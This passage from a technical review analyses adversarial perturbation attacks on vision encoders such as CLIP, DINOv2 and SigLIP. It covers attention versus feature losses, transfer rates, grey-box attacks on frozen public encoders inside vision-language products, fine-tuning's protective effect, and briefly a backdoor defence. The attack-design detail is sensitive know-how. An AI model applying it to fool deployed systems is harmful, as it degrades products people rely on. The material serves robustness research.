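| ViT-B | 85.7 → 1.6 | 71.7 → 2.0 | 49.4 → 0.8 |
| ViT-L | 87.9 → 1.0 | 74.4 → 1.9 | 53.1 → 1.3 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 → 7.4 | 72.9 → 7.5 | 52.3 → 4.2 |

ViT-G, the largest backbone, was somewhat more robust but still lost more than 85% of its score. Pulfer and colleagues suggest that smaller models are easier to attack because their features have fewer dimensions. The retrieval results only partly support this explanation, since ViT-L has longer feature vectors than ViT-B but did no better on the easy and medium sets.

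On CLIP, the attack reduced zero-shot top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 55.95% to 0.03% and top-5 accuracy from 83.39% to 0.21%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score about 0.1% and 0.5%. The attacked embeddings matched the correct class less often than random vectors would, which means they still depended on the original content.

### Patch tokens do more damage than the class token

The patch-token attack was stronger than the class-token attack on both classification and segmentation, even though the classifier uses the class token. A task is therefore not necessarily most vulnerable through the tokens it uses. Pulfer and colleagues also repeated both attacks on each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S, and attacking patch tokens did more damage in ten of them for both tasks.

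The patch-token attack moved the class token less than the class-token attack did but caused more classification errors, so the class token's movement doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. After the class-token attack on the last layer, the attacked class token had a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the clean one, and accuracy was 7.5%. After the patch-token attack, the similarity was −0.3 and accuracy was 0.1%.

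One possible reason is that the classification head also uses patch tokens, perhaps as an average. Pulfer and colleagues don't describe the head's input in enough detail to tell. Another possible reason is that reversing a vector isn't the most effective way to change its class. The larger movement may have been mostly in directions that the classifier barely uses.

It is also unclear how the attack combines the patch tokens. The method allows any form of aggregation, and the analysis of centring uses the average. If the attack also used the average, it would target another whole-image summary, because the average is the same however the tokens are arranged. The results would still show that attention losses are unnecessary, but they would be weaker evidence about the difference between local and whole-image features.

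Attacks on the middle layers were the least effective. When the target was the class token, accuracy was 27.1% after an attack on layer 3 but 91.1% after an attack on layer 6. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why. The universal perturbations against CLIP's attention, by contrast, worked best in the middle layers.

### Which tokens does the embedding loss use?

Silva and colleagues don't specify which tokens their embedding loss uses, but their wording suggests one vector for the whole image. They refer to the "image embedding" and explain the weaker result on depth estimation by contrasting spatial relations with information compressed into one vector. If the loss uses the class token, it acts directly on the feature that classification and retrieval use.

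EmbedAttack is a useful comparison because its description specifies which tokens it targets. According to *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, it maximises the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked embeddings, using the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth estimation. It starts from random noise and takes 20 PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

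Silva and colleagues used the same two DINOv2 backbones, datasets and budget as the earlier benchmark. Their clean scores and their scores for the two task-specific attacks also match. The table shows their results next to the EmbedAttack scores they left out.

| Attack | What the loss covers | mIoU, ViT-S/14 | mIoU, ViT-B/14 | RMSE, ViT-S/14 | RMSE, ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention loss | Attention between patch tokens | 0.008 | 0.010 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
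| Embedding loss | Not specified | 0.026 | 0.044 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| EmbedAttack | Patch tokens | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.29 |

EmbedAttack did about as much damage as the attention loss in fewer than a tenth of the steps. On depth estimation, it was slightly stronger on the small backbone and slightly weaker on the larger one. The apparent advantage of attacking attention on these tasks therefore almost disappears when the feature loss uses patch tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because Silva and colleagues may have copied the baseline scores and run their own attacks with different heads.

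EmbedAttack's classification results agree with those of Pulfer and colleagues in one respect: a loss on the class token is a powerful but imperfect way to attack a classifier. On STL10, a small dataset with ten classes, the class-token attack left 6% accuracy on DINOv2 ViT-S and 20% on ViT-B, while PGD on the classifier left 0% on both.

Silva and colleagues describe EmbedAttack as the first task-agnostic attack on vision transformer backbones, but the idea is older. The benchmark itself traces it to research from 2020 onwards on making self-supervised encoders more robust. Hu and colleagues also published a feature attack on CLIP in March 2024, four months before the benchmark. Their loss adds up the cosine similarity between each clean token and its attacked counterpart:

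L = Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_lp, f′_lp)

where l runs over the encoder's layers and p over the class token and all patch tokens. Because each token has its own term, the attack has an incentive to disturb every region of the picture. With a single average over the patches, by contrast, opposite changes in two regions could cancel out.

### The same comparison on CLIP

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared class and patch tokens as attack targets in CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. They gave the attacked pictures to LLaVA-1.5, which takes CLIP's patch tokens as input. The table shows CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100, for COCO captions, and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

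| Tokens and loss | CIDEr at 2/255 | CIDEr at 4/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Class token, cosine | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class and patch tokens, cosine | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens, cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| Patch tokens, Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

When both attacks used the same cosine loss and a budget of 2/255, the caption score was four times as high after the class-token attack as after the patch-token attack. Silva and colleagues found a gap in the same direction between their embedding loss and their attention loss. Neither the class-token attack nor the patch-token attack uses a loss on attention, so the choice of tokens alone could produce such a gap.

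Mei and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A loss on the class token changes the patch tokens only indirectly, because its gradient travels back to the pixels and the altered pixels then produce new patch tokens. For changes of equal size in the tokens each attack targets, they derive an upper limit on the ratio between the indirect and the direct effect:

(3 + ε) / √n

Here n is the number of patch tokens and ε is much smaller than 1. With 256 patch tokens, the indirect effect is at most about 19% of the direct one. This bound depends on the equal-size assumption, and a real attack may move the class token much further than it could move all the patch tokens. The class-token attack still removed more than 60% of the caption score, so the indirect effect is harmful too.

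In the last row, replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance made the patch-token attack about as weak as the cosine attack on the class token. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance loss can concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the language model's connecting layer hardly uses. This may be why Silva and colleagues' embedding loss was weak on captioning, if they did use the distance in their printed formula. However, EmbedAttack also uses a distance loss, and it worked well on DINOv2 with a larger budget.

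A fairer comparison would run separate attacks on the attention rows and the features of the same tokens, first for the patch tokens and then for the class token. All four attacks would use the same perturbation budget, number of steps and optimiser. This would show which loss works best, but not whether the changes in attention or in features cause the errors, because an attack on attention also changes the features.

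### Swapping the attention maps

Changes in attention maps can't show whether attention or the features are the weak point. Pulfer and colleagues show examples in which their feature attack visibly changed the class token's attention in DINO ViT-B, although the attack had no attention loss and they had computed it on a different backbone. Changing the features also changes the queries and keys, so a change in attention is an expected side effect.

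The swap suggested above for a detector can separate the two causes if a researcher runs it in both directions on a backbone:

1. Run the clean picture through the backbone and store the attention weights of every layer and attention head.
2. Run the attacked picture and store its attention weights in the same way.
3. Run the attacked picture again, but use the clean attention weights in every layer. The values still come from the attacked picture.
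4. Run the clean picture again with the attacked attention weights.

If attention is the main cause, restoring the clean weights in step 3 should repair most of the damage, and inserting the attacked weights in step 4 should reproduce it. If the features carry most of the damage, both steps should have little effect.

Restoring the clean attention weights in the attacked image and inserting the attacked weights into the clean image are both necessary tests, because damage to either the weights or the values might be enough by itself. Suppose a token in the clean image attends to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 1 and 0, so its output is 0.9. An attack changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and the values to 0.5 and 0.4, which reduces the output to 0.42. Restoring the clean weights raises it only to 0.49, which by itself suggests that attention hardly matters. But inserting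 the attacked weights into the clean image gives 0.2, which is further from 0.9 than the full attack's 0.42.

Changing attention in every layer measures its total effect, including how early attention errors alter later values. Changing one layer at a time would show where the effect occurs, but could miss damage that builds up gradually.

The test also needs a control for mismatched inputs. In normal use, a backbone never combines one picture's values with another picture's attention weights, so step 4 might cause errors even if the attacked weights were not especially harmful. Inserting attention weights from a picture with random noise of the same size, and from an unrelated clean picture, would show how much of the damage comes from the mismatch.

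The result may depend on the attack, as it did when Lovisotto and colleagues restored one clean key in DETR. Researchers should therefore run the swap on attacks with attention losses and attacks with feature losses. No one appears to have published such a test on an attacked CLIP or DINOv2 encoder.

### What recent studies measured instead

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what changes inside attacked transformers, but most do not isolate the causes. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares clean and attacked patch tokens after each part of a vision transformer. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the attacked tokens still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions. Activations changed earlier and more in the small network that processes each token separately than in the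 attention step, though the attention step's output also diverged strongly in the last three layers.

This is evidence that attention isn't the only vulnerable component. It doesn't show that the token-processing network starts the damage, because each component receives inputs that earlier components have altered. A component that amplifies a change may score worse than the component that introduced it.

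*AMRM-Pure* (2026) presents a method for removing perturbations from images. It reports that, in an attacked masked autoencoder, changes in the attention matrix followed the same trend as the error in the reconstructed image. Changes in the features could have increased both, so the correlation is consistent with either attention or the features being the weak point.

*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, sorts brain scans from the BraTS dataset into five groups by how widely attention spreads in the last layer of a ViT-Base model. Groups with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to attack, both in an ordinary model and in one trained on attacked images. But the groups may also differ in other ways that affect how easy they are to attack.

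Of these studies, *AtPatch* (2026) comes closest to an intervention. It deals with backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger later causes a chosen error. It detects abnormal attention maps while the model is running and redistributes their weights, which counters the trigger. This suggests that much of the backdoor's effect depends on attention. But a backdoor is part of the model's trained weights, so the result may not apply to a perturbation that an attacker optimises against an unmodified encoder.

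## Does the attack work without access to the exact model?

The most damaging attacks on CLIP and DINOv2 described so far use the target's own weights. A transfer attack uses the weights of another model, called the source. Success rates for transfer attacks in published tests range from about 2% to more than 90%.

A calculation for a single PGD step shows why a perturbation can lose most of its effect when it is transferred from the source model to the target. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction given by the source's gradient. If the target's gradient is equally large at every value and has the same sign as the source's at a share p of them, the step changes the target's loss by 2p − 1 times as much as a white-box step would. With 50% agreement the effect is zero, and with 55% it is a tenth of the white-box effect. Random noise does far less.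 In an image with 150,528 values, random signs typically produce about 1/√150,528, or 0.26%, of the white-box effect.

### CLIP perturbations on other image-text models

Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-B/16 and tested them on three other models, using pictures from Flickr30K. One target was a CLIP model whose image encoder is ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, encode the picture and the text separately and then combine them in a further encoder. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures for which the target no longer ranked a correct caption first.

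| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 2.50 | 5.27 | 7.66 |
| SGA | 3.86 | 6.43 | 11.24 |
| Attention loss | 2.61 | 5.42 | 6.13 |
| Embedding loss | 2.92 | 5.63 | 6.64 |
| Combined | 2.40 | 5.53 | 6.39 |

The combined attack succeeded on 99% of pictures on the source model, but on the targets it pushed every correct caption out of the top ten for only 0.1% of pictures with ALBEF and TCL and 0.9% with CLIP ResNet-101. The table can't show whether an attention loss transfers better than an embedding loss. The spacing of the ALBEF figures suggests that each score is based on about 960 pictures, so the gap between 2.40% and 2.92% is only five pictures. Random noise might also cause some of these errors, but it wasn't tested.

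Architecture doesn't explain the pattern. According to *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), ALBEF's image encoder is also a ViT-B/16, and TCL has the same design. Yet the perturbations did slightly more damage to a convolutional network from the CLIP family than to these two models, which share the source's type of image encoder but were trained differently. The way ALBEF and TCL search may contribute to this difference. They use embedding similarity only to select candidates, then rescore them with the combining encoder, which could correct some errors.

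Silva and colleagues' figures make it doubtful that SGA's lead comes from its joint use of pictures and text, as they claim. Gao and colleagues reached 9.59% on ALBEF, with the same dataset and measure, by changing one word in each caption and leaving the pictures unaltered. SGA's 3.86% is lower, so Silva and colleagues probably tested its altered pictures with the original captions. They don't state a perturbation budget for this test, but their other retrieval test used 2/255.

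### What a larger budget and altered captions add

Transfer is much stronger with a budget of 8/255 and changes to the captions. Gao and colleagues attribute weak transfer to overfitting, because the perturbation exploits details of the source model that other models don't share. SGA counters this by rescaling the current picture to several sizes at each step and adding up the gradients. When Gao and colleagues removed the resizing from an attack computed on ALBEF, success on TCL fell from 87.9% to 70.1%.

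The paper's own method adds variety in another way, by making five random mixtures of the clean picture, the previous attacked picture and the current one at each iteration. It computes an update from each mixture and selects the update that moves the current picture furthest from its caption. It then applies SGA's resizing.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) identified step size as another cause of weak transfer in *The Power of Decaying Steps*. Most transfer attacks use only the sign of each gradient value, and their success on other models can drop sharply as the number of steps grows. A sign step equals a gradient step multiplied by 1/|m|, where m is the gradient at that pixel value. If m falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the multiplier rises from 2 to 10, so the second move is as long as the first. Tao and colleagues never let the multiplier rise, which makes the second move a fifth as long. Step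 size may also help explain the weak transfer that Silva and colleagues measured, since they ran 250 steps, but they used a variant of Adam instead of sign steps and didn't test shorter runs.

The table compares attacks computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 with ten steps at 8/255. The figures are again success rates for ranking a correct Flickr30K caption first. The last row combines decaying steps with an earlier attack called SA-AET.

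| Attack | What it changes | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Picture | 3.13 | 4.43 | 13.03 |
| BERT-Attack | One word per caption | 9.59 | 11.80 | 30.40 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 8.55 | 10.01 | 29.50 |
| SGA | Both | 22.42 | 25.08 | 53.26 |
| Gao and colleagues | Both | 27.84 | 27.82 | 64.88 |
| SA-AET with decaying steps | Both | 42.34 | 43.52 | 73.18 |

The decaying steps account for part of the last row's lead. *The Power of Decaying Steps* reports that SA-AET reached 35.97% on ALBEF and 69.09% on CLIP ResNet-101 without them. The strongest version pushed all correct captions out of ALBEF's top ten for only 18.3% of pictures.

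Much of the success in this table comes from changing the text. BERT-Attack, which changes words in the caption, did as well on CLIP ResNet-101 (30.4%) as on the source model (28.3%), plausibly because a changed word can make the caption a worse description of the picture whichever model compares them. Someone who uploads a picture usually can't edit the captions or search terms it will be matched against, so the PGD row is a more realistic guide to what they could achieve. SGA and its successors would probably do better than PGD, even when changing only the picture.

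### Transfer within a training family

ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but different training objectives. Image-only PGD attacks succeeded on 24.0% of images when transferred from ALBEF to TCL and 35.8% from TCL to ALBEF, compared with 3.1% from CLIP ViT-B/16 to ALBEF. With SGA, the rates between ALBEF and TCL were about 88% and 92%. An attacker with a model closely related to the target is therefore much more likely to succeed than one with only an encoder of the same size and shape.

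Pulfer and colleagues tested this more broadly on 18 backbones from seven training methods, including DINO, DINOv2, masked autoencoders and masked Siamese networks (MSN). They attacked each backbone's features at a PSNR of 40 dB, then tested the resulting images on classification and segmentation heads attached to all the other backbones. Transfer was moderate at best and mostly rare. DINO and MSN backbones were the most susceptible, but they found no pattern that explained why. Attacks were more likely to transfer between backbones of different sizes from the same training method, though still inconsistently. Task-specific attacks also transferred inconsistently.

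The experiment provides less evidence about model families than its size suggests. Its 18 backbones form 306 pairs of different source and target models, but only 32 pairs share a training method, and 12 of those are between DINOv2 models. CLIP isn't among the 18. Pulfer and colleagues also average the results for classification and segmentation, so a middling score could mean some damage to both tasks or severe damage to one. Their attack doesn't use resizing or any other measure against overfitting, so the results show plain transfer, not the best an attacker could do.

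Such measures can greatly increase how often an attack computed on one image classifier misleads another. Tao and colleagues computed attacks on a ViT-B/16 classifier and tested them on other models. A plain iterative attack misled ResNet-50 on 18.0% of pictures and PiT-B, another vision transformer, on 29.0%. OPS, an attack that averages the gradient over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the picture, misled them on 93.9% and 97.7% when used with decaying step sizes.

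These rates don't apply directly to shared encoders. The classifiers were all trained to assign the same labels, so they have more in common than encoders with different training objectives. The budget was also probably 16/255, which Tao and colleagues state for a related test. Changing every pixel by that much produces about 40 times the mean squared change of a perturbation at 40 dB. Still, weak transfer under plain PGD is poor evidence that an encoder is safe from an attacker who optimises for transfer.

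### Why ignoring the attention gradient can help

Two methods from earlier work on classifiers improve transfer by ignoring part of the gradient. *Pay No Attention*, introduced in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), computes attention normally when it runs the picture through the network, but treats the attention weights as fixed when it works backwards to decide how to change the pixels. It recomputes the weights at the next step. A companion method, PatchOut, changes only a random subset of the picture's squares at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too much on any one combination of squares.

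Token Gradient Regularization, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023), keeps the attention gradient but reduces the variance of the gradients that pass back through each block. If the gradients at four tokens have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 9, the fourth token largely determines the attack's next step. Damping it makes the step depend more evenly on all four. An extreme gradient may be peculiar to the source model, in which case damping it should help the attack work on other models.

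Attacks aimed at attention can be very effective, but they were mostly white-box. When the attacker has the exact weights, any direction that raises the loss is useful, including one that depends on how a particular attention head matches queries with keys. That direction may do nothing on another model, which could explain why dropping the attention gradient helps attacks transfer. The effect of Pay No Attention suggests that attention patterns are more specific to a model than the features they combine.

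Measurements by Lovisotto and colleagues complicate this explanation. They found that the gradient through the attention weights was already very small in the early and middle layers, so dropping it from one of those layers would reverse the direction of the step only at pixels where the other contributions nearly cancel. The differences may add up over 12 layers and many steps, and this gradient is larger near the end of the network. Still, the improvement in transfer doesn't by itself show that attention patterns differ between models.

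### The evidence from detectors

If attention patterns were too model-specific to transfer, an attack that optimises only attention should do worse on a new model than one that optimises detection errors. Jayasundara and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of attack transfer between DETR and the DINO detector, both with ResNet-50 backbones, using a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The attention attack was dispersion, which drives all attention logits towards zero, and the detection-error attack was AFOG. The table gives the target model's mAP.

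| Source and target | Clean | AFOG | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to the DINO detector | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| The DINO detector to DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

Dispersion transferred better in both directions, by a clear margin from DETR to the DINO detector and by less than one point from the DINO detector to DETR. It removed about 75% of the DINO detector's mAP and 71% of DETR's, so an attention loss can produce a transferable perturbation.

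The perturbation more likely transferred from DETR to the DINO detector through the backbone than through shared attention patterns. The DINO detector's deformable attention doesn't compare queries with keys, so it has no counterpart to the logits attacked in DETR. But the changes in ResNet-50's features that disturb those logits could damage any detector that relies on similar features. Detectors usually start from a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, so these two may have begun with the same or closely related weights. Dispersion was also the stronger attack on each source model, and that strength may have carried over.

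Jayasundara and colleagues also list other scores that fit this explanation. Five older attacks, computed on substitute detectors with about twice the budget, reduced DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1 to between 12.7 and 28.6 mAP. The same attacks reduced the DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7. Each attack removed at least twice as large a share of the score from DETR, which has the convolutional backbone. The two detectors differ in more than their backbones, so a cleaner test would transfer the attention attack between two DETR models whose backbones have nothing in common. Jayasundara and colleagues report transfer for only one pair of detectors.

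### From CLIP to its detection and segmentation variants

Developers also adapt CLIP's encoder to tasks that need more spatial detail. DenseCLIP fine-tunes it for object detection, and ZegCLIP builds a segmentation model on it. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perturbation made for one of these models works on another. For detection, they used CLIP and DenseCLIP with ResNet-50 encoders and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how much the attack reduced each score, as a percentage of the clean score. The scores are mAP for detection and R@1 for finding captions.

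| Attack | Gradients from | DenseCLIP detection | CLIP retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CLIP | 15.8 | 99.8 |
| SGA | CLIP | 21.7 | 99.9 |
| PGD | DenseCLIP | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Joint optimisation | Both | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Two-stage attack | Both | 78.8 | 99.5 |

The attacks that use gradients from only one model transferred weakly, even though DenseCLIP's encoder was initialized from CLIP's. This limits the claim by Silva and colleagues that one attack is enough for every task on a backbone, because it assumes the tasks share the same weights. But the CLIP attacks in this test targeted CLIP's comparison of images with text, and an attack on local features might have damaged detection more.

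Optimising both losses together didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients often pointed in different directions and that the one from the detector dominated. Their two-stage attack separates them:

1. Attack DenseCLIP's detection loss with a budget of 6/255.
2. Keep that perturbation and add another of up to 2/255, which pushes CLIP's ranking of candidate texts away from the clean one.

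The order of the attacks matters. Attacking CLIP first, with the same division of the budget, removed 98.0% of the detection score but only 14.5% of the retrieval score, because the larger change made for the detector overrode the earlier one made for CLIP. CLIP needs only a small perturbation, so it makes sense to use most of the budget on the detector and attack CLIP last.

With the same budget of 8/255, the two-stage attack between CLIP ViT-B/16 and ZegCLIP removed 74.9% of the segmentation score and 91.7% of the retrieval score. With a budget of 4/255, divided equally, it removed 52.5% of the segmentation score but only 15.4% of DenseCLIP's detection score, no more than plain PGD on CLIP had removed at 8/255.

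The two-stage attack by Liu and colleagues needs the weights of both models, so it isn't a transfer attack in the usual sense. It shows that one image can defeat two related systems, but not that an attacker can succeed without access to one of them. One of their tables gives 89.8% instead of 78.8% for the main detection result. The lower figure is more credible because it matches the reported fall in mAP from 24.0 to 5.1.

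### One perturbation for many pictures and encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any picture and that works on many CLIP encoders. It selects its source models from a collection of openly available CLIP models and measures how the attack improves as that collection grows. A pattern that must work on several source models at once can't rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. SGA averages over resized pictures for the same reason. The method also has a targeted version, in which the attacker chooses a text that the altered pictures should match, and a version that produces an adversarial patch.

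The baseline for this work is ETU, an earlier universal attack on image-text models. In a retrieval comparison by Silva and colleagues, ETU pushed the correct COCO captions out of the top ten for 85.9% of pictures on CLIP ViT-B/16, with a budget of 12/255 and the ability to change the text too. Their own attack, which uses a separate perturbation for each picture, reached 99.3% at 2/255. This suggests that a universal attack is less effective, but its pattern needs no further optimisation for new pictures, so an attacker could apply it to thousands of uploads with almost no extra computation.

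The recent transfer tests still rely on older models. Tao and colleagues (2026) used ALBEF, TCL and two of the original CLIP encoders for retrieval, and Jayasundara and colleagues used detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. Neither study tested transfer to DINOv3 or to SigLIP 2, a more recent image-text encoder from Google. Both of these models were trained differently from the tested ones, and training mattered most in the comparisons above, so the published rates are a poor basis for predicting how vulnerable DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are.

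## What do systems built on a shared encoder inherit from it?

If a developer builds a product on a public encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged, an attacker can download a copy and compute exact gradients on it, even without access to the product's full weights. The attacker then doesn't have to rely on transfer between different models.

### A public part inside a closed product

Most vision-language models, including BLIP-2, consist of an image encoder, a language model and a connector that converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use. Mei and colleagues call an attack on the encoder alone a grey-box attack, because the attacker has the encoder's weights but not those of the other parts.

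The encoder is much smaller than the language model. Google's Gemma 3 uses an encoder with 400 million parameters, and its largest version has 27 billion in total, so an attack on the encoder involves about 1.5% of the network. To test what an attacker loses by ignoring the rest, Mei and colleagues ran their encoder attack, VEAttack, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255, then added a loss on all the hidden states of the language model. The added loss did not strengthen the attack on COCO captions, where the CIDEr score was 7.1 without it and 7.3 with it. It helped slightly on Flickr30K, lowering the score from 6.3 to 5.4. Adding the loss also raised the running time on COCO from 52 minutes to more than three hours.

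They proved that a linear connector can't absorb the damage if it keeps every direction of its input. If ΔZ is the change in the patch tokens and W is the connector's matrix, then

‖ΔZ W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) ‖ΔZ‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. They measured about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 in the encoder's output would still have a size of at least 6 when it reached the language model. LLaVA's connector turns 1,024 numbers per token into 4,096, so it has room to preserve every direction.

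The guarantee doesn't extend to every design. The connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network to compress each 2 × 2 group of features into one vector (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This compression may lose some of the change an attack makes to the features. Even a large change in the features may not alter the answer to a particular question.

### Which models reuse a public encoder?

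*SigLIP 2* (2025) introduces the successor to SigLIP, a Google encoder trained with a variation of CLIP's loss. It describes combining a pre-trained encoder with a pre-trained language model as the common way to build a vision-language model. It also reports that freezing the encoder had "essentially no impact on quality" in earlier experiments, which is a reason to leave the encoder unchanged.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP encoder that Google fine-tuned on visual assistant tasks, then froze and shared across the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. An attacker could therefore compute a perturbation with the smallest model's encoder and use it against the largest. Because of the fine-tuning, an attacker would do better to take the weights from Gemma 3 than from the original SigLIP release, although *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*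 (2026) calls Gemma 3's encoder "pure" SigLIP. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes a spatial reasoning model whose SigLIP encoder stayed frozen in both stages of training.

Other developers start from public weights and continue training them. Qwen3-VL starts from the official SigLIP 2 checkpoints. The encoder in Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL starts from a 400-million-parameter SigLIP, according to *VTCBench* (2025). *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and a third encoder with their weights fixed, and chose SigLIP for its results on fine detail and text. It then adapted SigLIP to images of varying size.

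Some models use encoders of their own. Alibaba trained the one in Qwen2.5-VL from scratch before switching to SigLIP 2 for the next generation, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two vision transformers, with 150 million and 550 million parameters, which Google froze during pre-training and used in all the models except the 12-billion-parameter one. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that training Gemma 4's encoder further, instead of keeping it frozen, greatly improved the resulting embeddings on tasks with images.

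Multimodal language models may be coming to rely on fewer vision encoders. In the ranking from *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the top nine combinations of encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2. But they use seven versions of it, which differ in size, patch width or input resolution, so a perturbation computed on one version would be a transfer attack against the others.

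Retraining removes an attacker's exact access only if the new weights stay private. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL's weights, so anyone can attack its retrained encoder directly, even in a closed product that uses the model unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private is better protected, but how much better depends on what the fine-tuning changed.

### Fine-tuned copies

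Pulfer and colleagues tested this by adapting three public backbones to ImageNet classification in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to selected matrices, replacing W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. They applied LoRA with rank 8 to the query and value matrices. In a ViT-B, each of these has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, while B and A together have 12,288. Over 12 layers, that makes about 295,000 trainable parameters, compared with 86 million in the backbone.

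The attacks were computed on the public backbones and tested on the adapted copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the ten classes of Imagenette. MAE stands for masked autoencoder and MSN for masked Siamese network.

| Attack | Backbone | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-agnostic | DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| Task-agnostic | MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
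| Task-agnostic | MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| Task-specific | DINOv2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| Task-specific | MAE | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| Task-specific | MSN | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

Every backbone fell below 16% accuracy with LoRA but kept at least 75% with full fine-tuning. The structure of LoRA suggests why. If a perturbation changes the input to a query matrix by d, the query changes by Wd + BAd, where W is the public matrix and BA is LoRA's update. The matrix A has only eight rows, so it maps a subspace of at least 760 of the 768 input dimensions to zero. For any d in that subspace, the query changes by Wd, exactly as it would with the public matrix. The key matrices and the network that processes each token separately also keep their public weights. Full fine-tuning can change how every layer responds to a perturbation in any direction.

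Pulfer and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Other factors, such as the learning rate or the length of training, may also have affected how much each method changed the backbone. Full fine-tuning that is brief or uses a low learning rate might protect much less than their results suggest. It is also hard to judge how much the attacks affected the fully fine-tuned copies without knowing their accuracy on clean images.

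The task-specific attack did about ten points more damage than the task-agnostic one to the fully fine-tuned MAE copy, and about nine points more to the MSN copy. The attacked classifiers had learned the same ImageNet labels as the fine-tuned copies, so an attacker who knows the product's task may regain some of the effectiveness that an attack loses to fine-tuning.

Adaptation in practice can be lighter than either method. *OliveGemma* (2026), a model that recognises Mediterranean and European food, applies LoRA to the language model and freezes SigLIP for the first 1,500 steps. According to one part of the description, it then trains the encoder at a tenth of the normal learning rate, but according to another, only the LoRA adapters are trained. If the second account is correct, OliveGemma still uses the unmodified public encoder.

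### From damaged features to wrong answers

Pulfer and colleagues also measured how much of the damage reaches the output of a complete vision-language model. They used PaliGemma, a Google model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a Gemma language model, and attacked the encoder without using the language model. The table shows CIDEr for COCO captions and accuracy on three kinds of question from VQAv2. The second column gives each PSNR as a root-mean-square change in grey levels.

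| PSNR | Change | CIDEr | Number questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 53.4 |
| 40 dB | 2.5 | 16.4 | 38.7 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 28.5 |

At 40 dB, the attack cut the caption score by 88% but lowered accuracy on yes/no questions only from 95.9% to 76.0%. These answers held up less well than that comparison suggests, because guessing would get about half of them right. The attack removed 19.9 of the 45.9 points above 50%, or 43%, which is close to the 46% loss on other questions, where guessing rarely succeeds.

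The language model can also answer some questions from their wording, whatever the encoder's features contain. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a zebra's colour, where the word "zebra" is enough to suggest black and white. Captioning depends more on the picture because it has no such question to start from.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to. They attacked the patch tokens of its encoder at 40 dB, without using the parts that process the user's prompt or draw the outline. The same point or box then produced a different outline. For this model they give only example pictures, which don't establish how often the attack works.

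### One perturbation for captions and questions

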